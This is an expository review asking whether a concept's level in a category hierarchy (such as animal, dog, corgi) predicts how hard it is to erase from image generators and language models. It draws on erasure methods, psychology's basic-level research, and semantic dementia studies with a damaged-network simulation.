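# Does a Concept's Position in a Category Hierarchy Predict How Hard It Is to Remove from a Neural Network?

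## Category levels, concept erasure and what counts as hard to remove

Concept erasure changes a trained neural network so that it no longer represents or produces a chosen concept. Engineers use it mostly on image generators. It saves them the cost of retraining a released model to stop it from drawing a copyrighted character, imitating an artist's style or producing a sexual image. A similar practice for language models, usually called machine unlearning, more often removes a fact or a body of knowledge.

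A corgi is a dog, a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, so a request to remove "dog" from a network is, on most readings, also a request to remove corgis. Broad categories like "animal" might be easier or harder to remove cleanly than narrow ones like "corgi", and removing them might do more or less damage to everything else. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by erasing matched targets at each level of one hierarchy with the same method and scoring. The existing evidence comes from psychology, patients with brain damage, the geometry of network representations and erasure experiments, and it is hard to compare without a common vocabulary.

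### Three levels in one small tree

The vocabulary for levels comes from psychology. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, defined a category as a number of objects that people consider equivalent, and a taxonomy as a system that relates categories by class inclusion. Each category lies wholly inside one other category, unless it is at the very top, and does not fill it: every dog is a mammal, but some mammals are not dogs. A category's level of abstraction is simply how inclusive it is. A small tree is enough to show all the relations that matter here:

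- animal
  - mammal
    - dog
      - corgi
      - labrador
    - cat
  - bird

"Dog" is a basic-level concept. The basic level is the middle of a category hierarchy, where people usually name things and where, Rosch and colleagues argued, categories differ most from one another. Their examples were "chair" and "car". Superordinate concepts are broader ("furniture", "vehicle") and subordinate concepts are narrower ("kitchen chair", "sports car"). The essay *Conceptual Organization* places "dog" between "animal" and "poodle".

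The tree has four rows but only three levels. Lake's lecture slides, *basic level*, give the usual convention that everything above the basic level is superordinate and everything below it is subordinate. "Animal" and "mammal" are therefore both superordinate.

Depth in a hierarchy is still an imperfect guide to category level. "Bird" and "mammal" are at the same depth, but Rosch reports in *Principles of Categorization* that the basic level for trees, fish and birds was one step higher than expected, at "tree" rather than "oak", for example. This suggests that "bird" is closer to a basic-level concept than "mammal" is. "Animal" is also a difficult case because people commonly use the word to mean "mammal", and Rosch and colleagues left it out of their experiments for that reason.

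In a category hierarchy, the ancestors of "dog" are "mammal" and "animal", its descendants are "corgi" and "labrador", and its sibling is "cat".

### Where a network holds a concept

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. If a layer outputs 1,000 numbers, each input corresponds to a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the layer's representation space. Inputs with similar content tend to be near one another in this space.

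A concept can then correspond to a direction in that space. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, find such a direction by running pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without. They average the activations on each side, subtract the average without the concept from the average with it, and scale the result to length one. This gives a concept vector, which points from the absence of a concept, such as "dog", towards its presence.

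Most of the erasure experiments on images use Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, a denoising network starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, and a decoder turns the compressed result into a picture. The prompt influences the picture through the denoising network's cross-attention layers, which is why so many edits are made there.

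### Three families of erasure method

Kim and Qi sort the methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and intervention at run time.

Fine-tuning carries on with training, towards a new goal. The edited network Φ should respond to the erased concept as the original network Φ₀ responded to some replacement, usually known as an anchor:

minimise ‖Φ(z, c_erase) − Φ₀(z, c_anchor)‖²

Here z is the noisy image partway through denoising, and the two c's are the text vectors of the two concepts. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until "a labrador" yields roughly what "a dog" used to yield. The engineer chooses the anchor, which also has a level in the category hierarchy. In *UnHype* (2026), which erases individual cat breeds, using "cat" as the anchor made the suppression spread to all cat breeds. Moving the anchor up to "animal" fixed this.

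Unlearning in language models often has a similar form. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) writes the objective as a sum of two losses. One pushes the model away from the material to forget, and the other preserves its behaviour on material to keep.

Closed-form editing skips the training loop. It treats the matrices that carry text into the cross-attention layers as the unknowns in a least-squares problem and solves for them directly. *SPEED* (2025) describes the much-used method UCE as a balance of two errors. For one target and one concept to keep, and leaving out the weighting, the sum looks like this:

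‖W c_erase − W₀ c_anchor‖² + ‖W c_keep − W₀ c_keep‖²

W₀ is the old matrix and W is the new one. The left-hand term moves the target towards its anchor, and the right-hand term penalises any change to the concept that should stay. Nested concepts are hard to separate this way because the same matrix multiplies every text vector. If the vectors for "dog" and "labrador" are nearly the same, no W of moderate size can map them to very different outputs. Editing one therefore also changes the other, which is useful when the target is "dog" but a problem when the target is only "labrador".

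Activation steering, the run-time method that matters most here, leaves the weights alone. CASteer, the method that Wu and colleagues set out to improve, changes each activation c by subtracting the concept vector f, in proportion to how far c already points along it:

c′ = c − β · max(⟨f, c⟩, 0) · f

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, and β sets the strength of the edit. With f = (1, 0), c = (3, 4) and β = 1, the result is (0, 4), so the edit removes the part of c along f and leaves the rest unchanged. Switching off this edit is much easier than undoing a change to the weights.

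The formula also changes any other concept that points partly along f. When Wu and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion away from the video-game character Sonic, the cartoon beagle Snoopy was drawn as an ordinary dog. At the default threshold, the edit was applied to 65% of the activations it should have left alone and missed 21% of those it should have changed. To reduce this, they remove from f some or all of the part it shares with the concepts to keep. When they removed all of the shared part, Snoopy stayed recognisable even when Snoopy was the concept to be erased.

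### Three questions in place of one

Someone who finds that "animal" was hard to erase could mean at least three things, and each needs its own measurement.

One measure of removal is suppression, meaning how rarely the edited model produces the target when asked for it. Suppression is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to overstate. *TRACE* (2025) defines complete erasure as leaving the model with no distinguishable representation of the concept at any point in generation, which is a much stronger condition than keeping the concept out of the output. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) also considers persistence, which is whether the suppression lasts when someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

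Another is propagation, the extent to which the removal reaches the target's descendants. The last is collateral damage, the loss of concepts outside the target and its descendants. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, state the rule for a tree of concepts. The set to erase is the target and everything below it, and the set to preserve is everything else. Applied to the small tree, it gives this:

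| Target | Should go with it | Should survive |
|---|---|---|
| animal | mammal, bird, dog, cat, corgi, labrador | nothing in the tree |
| mammal | dog, cat, corgi, labrador | animal, bird |
| dog | corgi, labrador | animal, mammal, bird, cat |
| labrador | nothing | animal, mammal, bird, dog, cat, corgi |

If an engineer erases "dog" and the model can no longer draw a labrador, that counts as a success. Collateral damage includes losing the ability to draw a cat after erasing "dog", or losing "dog" after erasing "labrador", even though every labrador is a dog.

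Erasing a concept should change its ancestors in the hierarchy only where they include that concept. After "dog" is erased, a request for a mammal should still produce a horse or a cat, but no longer a dog. A test that counts any change in "mammal" as damage would therefore lower the score of a successful edit.

The rule determines which concepts belong on which side, but experimenters still have to decide how to combine the results. Saha and colleagues average over the whole erase set. In an invented example, one method reduces "dog" to 4% but leaves "corgi" at 50% and "labrador" at 60%, while another leaves all three at 38%. Both average 38%, although the first has a problem with propagation to the breeds and the second with suppression.

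In *Erasing More Than Intended*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) measure accuracy separately on three things: the erased concept, its synonyms and paraphrases, and similar concepts that should survive. In one group of tests, they erased a concept such as "goldfish" and then asked for relatives such as "guppy" and "koi". The method Receler reduced accuracy on the erased concepts from 83.3% in the unedited model to 4.2%, but accuracy on the relatives also fell, from 92.1% to 36.7%. Another method, MACE, left accuracy higher on both the erased concepts (13.9%) and the relatives (66.9%). Whether the concepts count as harder to remove with Receler or with MACE therefore depends on which score is used.

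The labels on such scores can be misleading. Amara and colleagues call the goldfish tests "subset-superset", but goldfish, guppy and koi are siblings in the sense used here. Their list of synonyms for "cat" includes "tabby", which is closer to a descendant. In Saha and colleagues' tree, the children of "car" are phrases such as "red car" and "small car", so propagation there means that erasure reaches a car with an added adjective, not a narrower kind of car. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) works on a classifier that outputs only broad labels, so forgetting "Persian cat" there means no longer labelling Persians as cats while still labelling tabbies as cats.

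### A broader target is a different task

The two right-hand columns add up to six in every row of the table. In general, if a tree has n concepts and the target has d descendants, there are n − 1 − d concepts to protect. Moving up the tree therefore makes propagation more demanding and collateral damage within the tree less of a concern. When the target is "animal", at the top, nothing in the tree should survive, so an edit that wrecked the whole model would get a perfect score. The same edit would fail badly as an erasure of "labrador", because it would also destroy the concepts that should be kept. A fair test of a broad target has to include concepts from outside the tree, such as cars and chairs.

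*DyME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) measures a target's breadth by its "concept scope", the number of unit concepts it covers. Scope ranges from 1 to 62 in the paper's benchmark of fictional characters, series and brands. An image counts as a failure if any member of the target appears in it. This rule is reasonable for a takedown request, but it gets stricter as the target grows. If each member had an independent 5% chance of still appearing in an image after removal, a one-member target would fail 5% of the time and a 62-member target about 96% of the time, even though the method removed each member equally well.

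Liu and colleagues' preservation test also gets harder. For series and brands, a classifier's top five predictions for an image must all belong to the correct series or brand. Unedited Stable Diffusion passed 72.5% of the time for small series, 51.5% for large series and 7.5% for large brands. Comparing raw scores across levels would therefore blame erasure for failures that the unedited model already had. For this reason, Liu and colleagues give more weight to the gaps between methods and to how fast each method degrades than to the absolute scores.

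The closest thing to a controlled comparison of levels is a medical study by Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025), *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*. They trained a model on chest X-ray records with four nested levels (institution, patient, imaging study and report section). They then kept the sections to forget the same and varied only how much of the hierarchy the forgetting request included. Institution-level requests removed somewhat more of the material to forget than section-level requests, but also did somewhat more damage to the material to keep. On the material to forget, where lower is better, the four existing methods they tested scored 42.2 to 44.7 with institution-level requests and 48.9 to 52.3 with section-level requests. On the material to keep, the ranges were 47.5 to 53.8 and 54.2 to 56.5.

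This result concerns a part-whole hierarchy, in which a patient's file is part of an institution's records, rather than a hierarchy of kinds such as "animal" and "corgi". Rosch and colleagues excluded part-whole hierarchies from their materials. The broader requests also contained more identifying details, which may have helped by themselves.

### Properties that vary along with level

Even with fair scoring, a difference in removal difficulty between levels may not be caused by level itself, because at least four other properties tend to change as one moves up or down the hierarchy.

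Word frequency is the most obvious confound. "Dog" is a more common word than "mammal" or "corgi", so if "dog" is unusually hard to remove, the reason may be its place at the basic level or only its frequency. Frequency can have this effect without any hierarchy. Krishnan and colleagues trained small language models on 10,000 made-up biographies, showed the models one group of them ten times as often as the others, and then had the models unlearn facts from each group. Accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both the common and the rare biographies, but when the models had to complete sentences from the biographies, they were still about 20 percentage points more accurate on the common ones. The exception was training the models to answer "I don't know", which left sentence completion almost intact for both groups. Facts that were rare in the training data were also easier to remove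 from OLMo-7B, a full-sized language model with public training data.

A concept with more descendants can be harder to remove simply because there are more concepts to erase. Liu and colleagues had models erase between 5 and 20 classes from CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of everyday images in 100 classes. With 20 targets, the combined scores of three established methods fell to around 30%, even though the classes were not nested and each test image involved only one of them. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) addresses the problem of many targets by grouping them under a shared parent and suppressing each group together, instead of using a separate set of parameters for every target.

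Narrow concepts also tend to have more close siblings. The labrador, for example, is one of many dog breeds, most of them similar in shape. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) finds that four animal subtypes overlap heavily with their neighbours inside an image generator, while "castle" overlaps much less. Erasing a concept can therefore damage similar ones that were meant to be kept. *UnHype* reports a test that erases two members of a group of lookalikes and keeps three, in which UCE and a related method, RECE, cut the erased classes to about 3% and the kept ones to under 6%.

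Broader categories usually vary more in appearance, so animals differ more from one another than corgis do. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that existing methods work well on a target like Pikachu, which always looks much the same, and poorly on one like "violence", because they represent each target with a single signal. In the paper's examples, methods that removed bloodshed left gunfights and riots in place. Cai and colleagues instead represent the target with several cluster centres. On a standard set of problem prompts, this left 5.2% of images flagged as inappropriate, compared with 12.2% for ESD, a well-known fine-tuning method. However, "violence" is not a superordinate category of objects, and it differs from Pikachu in much more than breadth.

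The variety of a concept's training pictures can change while its category level stays the same. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) taught a generator new versions of "castle", "mountain" and "arena" from more or less varied sets of pictures, and the less varied versions tended to crowd out other concepts in the same image. The experiment measured crowding out, not ease of erasure, but the same design would work for erasure because it changes only the range of pictures and keeps the word and its level fixed.

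## What research on human categories predicts

Psychologists' main explanations for why people prefer the middle of a category hierarchy depend on which features go with which categories. A network trained on people's pictures and captions could learn the same pattern of features. None of these psychologists wrote about erasure, so the predictions about networks at the end of this section are inferences from their work.

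### What people know at each level

Rosch and colleagues built nine hierarchies of everyday objects, with 90 names in all. Two hundred students wrote down attributes of the objects, 20 students to a name, and the researchers kept any attribute that at least six of the 20 had listed. Seven judges then corrected the lists. The average number of attributes at each level, for six of the hierarchies, was:

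| Hierarchy | Broad name (e.g. furniture, bird) | Middle name (e.g. chair, sparrow) | Narrow name (e.g. kitchen chair, song sparrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Trees | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Birds | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

The final lists had no attributes for furniture in general, but an average of seven for tables, lamps and chairs. Narrowing "chair" to "kitchen chair" added no attributes, and "living room chair" added only that it is large and soft and has a cushion. In all six hierarchies of fruit and man-made objects, the number of attributes rose sharply from the broad names to the middle ones, and rose less from the middle names to the narrow ones.

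Trees, fish and birds were exceptions, with a basic level one step higher than expected. The lists had 14 attributes for "bird" and only two more for a particular kind of bird. Rosch and colleagues had based their expectation on anthropologists' work on plant names. They thought it most likely failed because their city-dwelling students did not know the attributes that distinguish an oak from a maple. They also used knowledge to explain the lower basic level for mammals, saying that people in their culture treat "dog" as basic because they know more about mammals than about other animals.

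Other measures put the basic level in the same place. When students described the muscle movements they make in using an object, they agreed on about one movement for furniture, 12 for kinds of furniture such as chairs, and 12 for narrower kinds. Movement has no direct counterpart in a network that learns only from pictures and text, but shape does. The researchers traced photographs of objects from 16 categories, such as dogs, cars and chairs, scaled the outlines to the same size and laid them over one another. In 15 of the 16 categories, outlines overlapped more with each other than with outlines of other members of the same superordinate category. The further gain in overlap within subordinate categories was much smaller.

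They also averaged pairs of outlines and asked students to identify the results. Students correctly named 25 of 32 averages of two objects from the same basic-level category. When the two objects shared only a superordinate, students picked the right superordinate for 11 of 32, and did no better than chance when they could not recognise either object. Dogs seem to have a typical shape that animals in general lack. If this is also true inside an image generator, an edit meant to remove "animal" has no single picture to target.

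Naming gave the most one-sided result. When students named pictures of 54 objects, 1,595 of their 1,618 names were at the basic level. The proportion hardly changed when the set included two kinds of guitar or chair, which only subordinate names could distinguish. Students were also quickest to confirm that a picture matched a basic-level name, taking 535 milliseconds, compared with 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate names.

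Word frequency does not explain why students preferred basic-level names to superordinate ones. The superordinate name was the more common word in nine of the 15 comparisons that Rosch and colleagues could make, yet students almost never used it. The researchers had no frequencies for the subordinate names, most of which are phrases, so frequency could still partly explain the preference for basic-level names over subordinate ones.

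### Cue validity and category utility

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level by cue validity, the probability P(c|f) that an object belongs to category c given that it has feature f. Suppose a set contains only a corgi, a labrador, a Siamese cat and a Persian cat. All four have eyes and breathe, both dogs bark and fetch, both cats meow and climb trees, and only the corgi has short legs. "Barks" then has a cue validity of 1 for "dog", because every animal in the set that barks is a dog, and 0.5 for "corgi".

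Adding up the cue validities of all seven features gives 7 for "animal", 4 for "dog" and 2.5 for "corgi". The broadest category always scores highest, because anything that barks is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a dog. The psychologist Gregory Murphy raised this objection in 1982, and Corter and Gluck accept it in *Explaining Basic Categories* (1992). But Rosch and colleagues meant to count only features that a category's members have in common. Counted that way, "animal" scores 2, "dog" 3 and "corgi" 2.5, so the middle level scores highest. The drawback is having to decide how common a feature must be to count.

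Category utility avoids that decision. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, introduced the idea, and their later paper derives it from a guessing game. Half of the animals in the toy set bark, so a person who knows nothing else about an animal might guess "it barks" half of the time. The chance that the animal barks and the person guesses so is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the person knows that the animal is a dog, the chance rises to 1. A category's utility is this improvement, added up over all features and multiplied by how often the category comes up:

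CU(c) = P(c) · Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

For "dog", having eyes and breathing add nothing, because every animal in the set shares these features. Barking and fetching add 0.75 each, meowing and climbing trees subtract 0.25 each, and short legs add 0.1875. The total is 1.1875, and since half of the animals are dogs, the utility is 0.59. "Corgi" has a higher total, 1.9375, but only a quarter of the animals are corgis, so its utility is 0.48. "Animal" scores zero because everything in the set is an animal, so the label adds no information.

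The last row of the table adds four vehicles that have none of the seven features.

| Measure | Animal | Dog | Corgi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue validity, all features | 7 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Cue validity, features common to all members | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Category utility among four animals | 0 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Category utility among four animals and four vehicles | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

With vehicles in the set, "animal" becomes the most useful category, although nothing about the animals has changed. Corter and Gluck found the same problem in real data, using the attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments from Rosch and colleagues' experiment. When they compared each hierarchy only with itself, category utility picked out all nine basic-level categories. For fruit, the averages were 0.69 for subordinates, 1.13 for basic-level categories and 0 for the superordinate. After they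 added an invented superordinate that shared no features with the real one, the measure picked out only five of the nine, and "fruit" scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". They argue that real superordinates share some features, which would make "fruit" less distinctive. When they let the invented superordinate share two features with fruit, "apple" and "peach" again scored higher than "fruit".

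An erasure test has a similar weakness. "Dog" looks more distinct when the concepts to be preserved are cars and chairs than when they are cats and wolves, so two experimenters could rank the levels of the hierarchy differently with the same model and the same edit.

Experiments with invented categories give better evidence that features matter more than depth. Corter and Gluck describe one by Murphy and Smith (1982), who taught people names for made-up tools at three levels of a hierarchy. People confirmed middle-level names fastest, at 678 milliseconds, versus 723 for the narrow names and 879 for the broad ones. Because the names were newly learned, everyday word frequency could not have caused the difference.

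Hoffmann and Ziessler (1983) taught each of three groups a different hierarchy of drawings. All three hierarchies had two categories at the top, four in the middle and eight at the bottom, but the features of the drawings were distributed differently in each. The top level behaved as basic in the first hierarchy, the middle level in the second and the bottom level in the third. Category utility was highest at the basic level in each hierarchy, although in the first the middle level tied with it. A concept's position alone therefore cannot make it basic.

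### Why penguins are an exception

A simpler explanation is that a basic-level category is both informative and distinctive, a combination psychologists call differentiation. Murphy calls a category informative if it has many features, so people learn a lot from knowing that something belongs to it. A category is more distinctive the more it differs from contrasting categories. "Animal" is distinctive but not very informative. "Corgi" is informative but not very distinctive, because corgis share many features with other dogs. "Dog" is fairly informative and fairly distinctive, because dogs resemble one another and differ from cats.

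Murphy and Brownell (1985) tested the idea on unusual members of a category. Unlike a robin, a penguin looks different from most other birds, so "penguin" is distinctive as well as informative even though it is a subordinate concept. If differentiation matters, people should identify a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird, and Murphy and Brownell found that they do. In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) treat this result as evidence against the view that people always recognise an object at the basic level first and work out the other levels afterwards.

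Category utility handles this case poorly because it multiplies by how common a category is. Most people rarely encounter penguins, which lowers the utility of "penguin" however unusual penguins look. Differentiation may be the better guide for erasure, since a concept can be easy to separate from its siblings without being common.

### The preferred level moves with knowledge

Tanaka and Taylor studied 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience, and used each group as novices in the other's field. When listing features outside their field, people added many more at the basic level than at the subordinate level. In their own field, they added nearly as many for "robin" or "beagle" as for "bird" or "dog". In either field, about three quarters of the subordinate features belonged to only one breed or species, so experts had more features that distinguish siblings.

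Experts also named pictures differently in their own field. Bird experts used subordinate names for 74% of the bird pictures, and dog experts for 40% of the dog pictures. Outside their field, the experts used subordinate names only 21% of the time, even though they nearly always knew the right one. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that birdwatchers name birds more precisely because birdwatching mostly involves identifying species, whereas dog experts usually train, groom or breed dogs of one or two breeds.

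Reaction times show the same pattern. Dog experts took 608 milliseconds to confirm a dog's breed and 630 to confirm "dog", but 824 to confirm a bird's species and 737 to confirm "bird". Bird experts confirmed a bird's species about as fast as "bird" (635 and 616), but were clearly slower to confirm a dog's breed than "dog" (731 and 638).

The category hierarchy is the same for experts and novices, so it cannot alone determine which level people prefer. Tanaka and Taylor still treat "dog" as the basic level for experts, because it is the broadest level at which the animals have similar shapes, and they take expertise to make the level below it easier to reach. Their reading seems right for shape, which does not depend on what the viewer knows. But it also means that "basic level" can refer either to how objects resemble one another or to how people name them, and these can pick out different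 levels.

### Basic-level names in two vision-language models

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) looked for the naming preference in two open models that take pictures and text as input, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct (11B) and Molmo 7B-D. They sampled 50 images from each of the 565 categories in Ecoset, a collection of about 1.5 million images, for a total of 28,250. They asked each model to describe the main subject "in minimal words" and counted a response as basic-level if it contained the category's label.

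Llama used the label for 17,030 images (60%) and Molmo for 14,766 (52%). Both models used it slightly more often for living things than for other objects (63% versus 59% for Llama, calculated from the counts). Sawyer and colleagues then told the models to name the kind of expert who would study the object, claim to be one, and describe the object again. Use of the label fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo, and they interpret this drop as parallel to the shift in human experts.

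These results are weaker evidence of a basic-level preference than they may appear. Ecoset's makers chose its categories partly by how often people use the words, which gave common words an advantage, and Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. A response without the label could also be a synonym or a mistake rather than a name from another level. A more specific name such as "passenger plane" would count as basic-level if the label were "plane". With the expert prompt, introductions such as "I am a Marinier" used up part of the 30-token limit, which left less room for the label.

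Even a strong naming preference would be weak evidence of how a model stores concepts. A model could have a separate concept vector for "corgi" and still answer "dog" because most captions of corgis use that word. In Sawyer and colleagues' experiment, the expert prompt changed how often the labels appeared without changing any of the models' weights. Tanaka and Taylor's novices likewise knew names of species and breeds that they did not use. An erasure edit acts on the weights or activations, so the most relevant evidence is how much the representations of "corgi" and "labrador" overlap, which the naming study did not measure.

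### Two predictions for erasure

The human evidence supports at least two conflicting expectations about which concepts should be hard to remove. Both assume that networks represent features roughly as people list them.

One possibility is that distinctness determines how hard a concept is to remove, because an edit has to target features that the surviving concepts lack. In the toy set, the corgi has five features, and the labrador shares four of them. Removing all five would badly damage "labrador", while removing only short legs would leave an animal that still barks and fetches. Erasing a subordinate concept should therefore tend to damage its siblings. Dogs have four features in common and cats share only two of them, so erasing "dog" should damage "cat" less than erasing "corgi" damages "labrador".

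Judged by distinctness alone, "animal" should be even easier to remove cleanly, because the vehicles share none of its features. But the animals all share only two features, and an edit aimed at those two might leave much of "dog" and "cat" intact. The likely problem with removing a superordinate concept is poor propagation to its members, while the likely problem with removing a subordinate concept is collateral damage to similar concepts. If both problems count, basic-level concepts should do best overall, as the differentiation account would suggest.

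Alternatively, the concepts with the most features may be the hardest to remove. In people, a basic-level concept such as "dog" comes with many attributes, a recognisable shape and a name that children learn early and adults use constantly. If a network also ties "dog" to many features, an edit could remove some of them and leave enough of the others to bring the concept back. Basic-level concepts would then need the strongest edits to suppress and would return most readily after further fine-tuning. "Corgi" adds much less to "dog" than "dog" adds to "animal", so a small change might be enough to make the model draw some other dog instead. Patients who lose concepts after brain damage offer a partial check on whether richly connected concepts survive longer.

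Both predictions can be true, because distinctness mainly concerns collateral damage, while richness mainly concerns suppression and persistence. Removing "dog" might require a strong edit but still leave "cat" intact. To test the predictions separately, an experimenter could adjust the strength of each edit until "animal", "dog" and "corgi" were equally well suppressed, then compare the edits' strength and collateral damage.

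Another useful test would compare concepts at the same depth. If differentiation matters and level does not, "penguin" should be easier than "robin" to erase without harming other birds, and erasing "bird" should affect robins more reliably than penguins. To test expertise, researchers could take two copies of one model and train only one of them further to tell dog breeds apart. If that training made the breeds more distinct inside the model, erasing "corgi" should damage "labrador" less in the trained copy. The cleanest design would be to train a small network on each of Hoffmann and Ziessler's three hierarchies, using their drawings. The tree has the same shape in all three, so if the level that was easiest to erase changed with the features, position in the tree could not explain the change.

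## Which concepts brain damage removes first

Semantic dementia is a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and objects but spares most other abilities until its late stages. Patients speak in fluent, grammatical sentences and remember day-to-day events, but may not know what a zebra is. The damage centres on the front of the temporal lobes, usually on both sides of the brain. Because the disease affects every kind of concept and researchers can test the same patient for years, it provides some of the oldest evidence on whether broad or narrow concepts are lost first.

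### From "zebra" to "horse" to "animal"

Warrington (1975), in *The Selective Impairment of Semantic Memory*, studied three patients who could no longer recognise common objects. With both pictures and words, they had lost more knowledge of subordinate categories than of superordinate ones. McClelland, Rogers and colleagues (2009), in *Semantic Cognition*, describe this as the first report of semantic dementia. They give the example that knowledge of a tiger's fur, which it shares with many other animals, is much more robust than knowledge of its stripes.

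A later study, *Charting the progression in semantic dementia* (Hodges, Graham and Patterson, 1995), followed one patient, JL, for two years and shows the order in which he lost concepts. At first, he could list animals and household items almost normally, but he could think of hardly any musical instruments or breeds of dog. He could still sort pictures into living things and man-made objects long after he had begun to struggle to sort them into narrower groups or by attributes such as an animal's size or ferocity.

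Hodges and colleagues also asked JL to name the same 260 drawings on four occasions. At one stage he called every land animal a cat, a dog or a horse. Over time, more of his answers named only a broad category, and eventually he began to lose even the broadest distinction, between living and man-made things. In the first session, he sometimes gave a name from the wrong category but never confused living things with man-made ones. By the fourth, almost half of his wrong-category answers made that mistake.

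*Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2004) reports the same pattern in a larger group, based on 57 sessions in which 15 patients named 48 drawings. In the sessions with the lowest scores, patients more often gave no name or one that was correct but too general. As scores fell, wrong names from the same broad domain, such as one animal's name for another, became more common and then less common. Patients rarely called an animal by the name of an object, or the reverse.

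Patients also sorted pictures and words more accurately into living and man-made things than into narrower groups such as land, air and water creatures. Part of that advantage could come from guessing, because the broad sort had two piles and the narrow sorts had three. Drawing avoids this problem. When three patients drew animals and objects from memory, they almost never left out features common to the whole domain, such as an animal's eyes, but often left out distinctive ones. One patient drew a camel without its hump when copying pictures from memory, and another gave a swan four legs.

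Temporarily disrupting a healthy brain has a similar effect. McClelland and colleagues describe experiments that used magnetic pulses to interfere with the front of the temporal lobe. The pulses impaired people's ability to identify something as a golden retriever more than their ability to identify it as a dog.

These results give mixed support to the idea that concepts with the most features are the hardest to remove. Patients keep the concepts of familiar, typical animals such as the dog longer than that of the zebra, although both are basic-level concepts. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* treats familiarity, typicality and specificity as three separate influences on what patients keep. Across levels of the hierarchy, however, having many features does not seem to protect a concept. Rosch and colleagues' students listed almost no attributes for vehicles in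 general, yet McClelland and colleagues report that even severely impaired patients can recognise things as vehicles or animals as well as healthy people can.

### Why a damaged network keeps "animal"

Rogers and colleagues built a small neural network to explain this order. One group of units stood for visual properties, such as having limbs, and another for names and verbal descriptions. The two groups were connected only through a third, the semantic units. The researchers trained the network on 48 invented objects, eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. The objects' features overlapped roughly as they do in the lists and drawings that healthy people produce. Nobody assigned meanings to the semantic units, but similar objects came to produce similar patterns of activation across them.

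To imitate the disease, the researchers deleted the network's connections at random, repeating this 100 times at each level of severity. They divided the patients' naming sessions into four groups by accuracy, and the network matched these groups most closely with 10%, 20%, 25% and 35% of its connections deleted. Its errors changed with severity much as the patients' did.

An invented example shows why random damage has this effect. Suppose the pattern for each living thing consists of three numbers:

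- The first is 10 for animals and −10 for plants.
- The second is 3 for birds and −3 for fish.
- The third is 1 for the robin and −1 for the canary.

A robin is then (10, 3, 1), and the sign of each number determines the matching label. If damage shifts every number by up to 2, the network may label the robin a canary but will still label it a bird. Shifts of up to 5 could also make the network label it a fish, which is still an animal. Only a shift of more than 10 could make the network label it a plant. As damage increases, the network therefore loses "robin" first, then "bird" and finally "animal".

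In the real simulation, feedback between the groups of units makes the errors worse. The patterns for zebra and horse are nearly the same, and the network keeps them apart partly by activating features that only the zebra has, such as stripes. If damage stops those features from activating, the remaining pattern matches the horse's, and the feedback pulls it further towards "horse". With heavier damage, the patterns for all the animals merge. The network can then no longer name any specific animal, but it may still produce "animal", because that name is right for all of them.

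Frequency helps determine which name replaces a lost one. McClelland and colleagues give an example from a simulation of children's learning, in which a dog appeared ten times as often as each of four other land animals. A network that could not yet tell the five apart would be right 10 times out of 14 by calling all of them "dog". JL's habit of calling every land animal a cat, a dog or a horse could have a similar cause.

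How closely objects resemble one another also affects the type of error. Animals share many features, so a distorted pattern for one animal often matches the pattern for another and produces a wrong name. Distorted patterns for man-made objects, which share fewer features, are more likely to produce no name. Rogers and colleagues found this difference in both the network and the patients.

Fruit provides the best evidence that similarity matters more than level. Fruits are living things, but they look more like small man-made objects than like animals. Rogers and colleagues therefore predicted that damage would make the network confuse fruits with objects, and it did in their simulation. They then gave patients 64 items to sort, including fruits and vegetables. The most severely impaired patients sorted pictures of fruit as living or man-made no better than chance, and sometimes worse, but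 they sorted the same pictures almost perfectly when the choices were land animals, air creatures, and fruits and vegetables. The results for words were less clear, partly because few severely impaired patients took that test.

Patients did better at sorting fruit from animals than at sorting living things from objects. This is the opposite of what we would expect if broad categories survived longest, because "living thing" is above "fruit" in the category hierarchy. But the two tasks also differed in visual similarity, since fruit looks very different from animals and much more like the objects used in the broader task.

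The choice of alternatives also has a large effect on whether a patient seems to have lost a concept in other tests. Rogers and colleagues read 80 words aloud to two severely impaired patients and asked them to pick the matching picture from two. When the word was "duck", the other picture might be a penguin, a goat or a trumpet. The patients did worst when the two pictures were closely related and best when they were unrelated.

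### When the order reverses

Healthy people usually recognise objects fastest at the basic level. In *Object categorization* (2007), Rogers and Patterson found that patients with impaired conceptual knowledge were more accurate with superordinate categories than with basic-level ones. Healthy people also did better with superordinate categories when they had to answer faster than usual.

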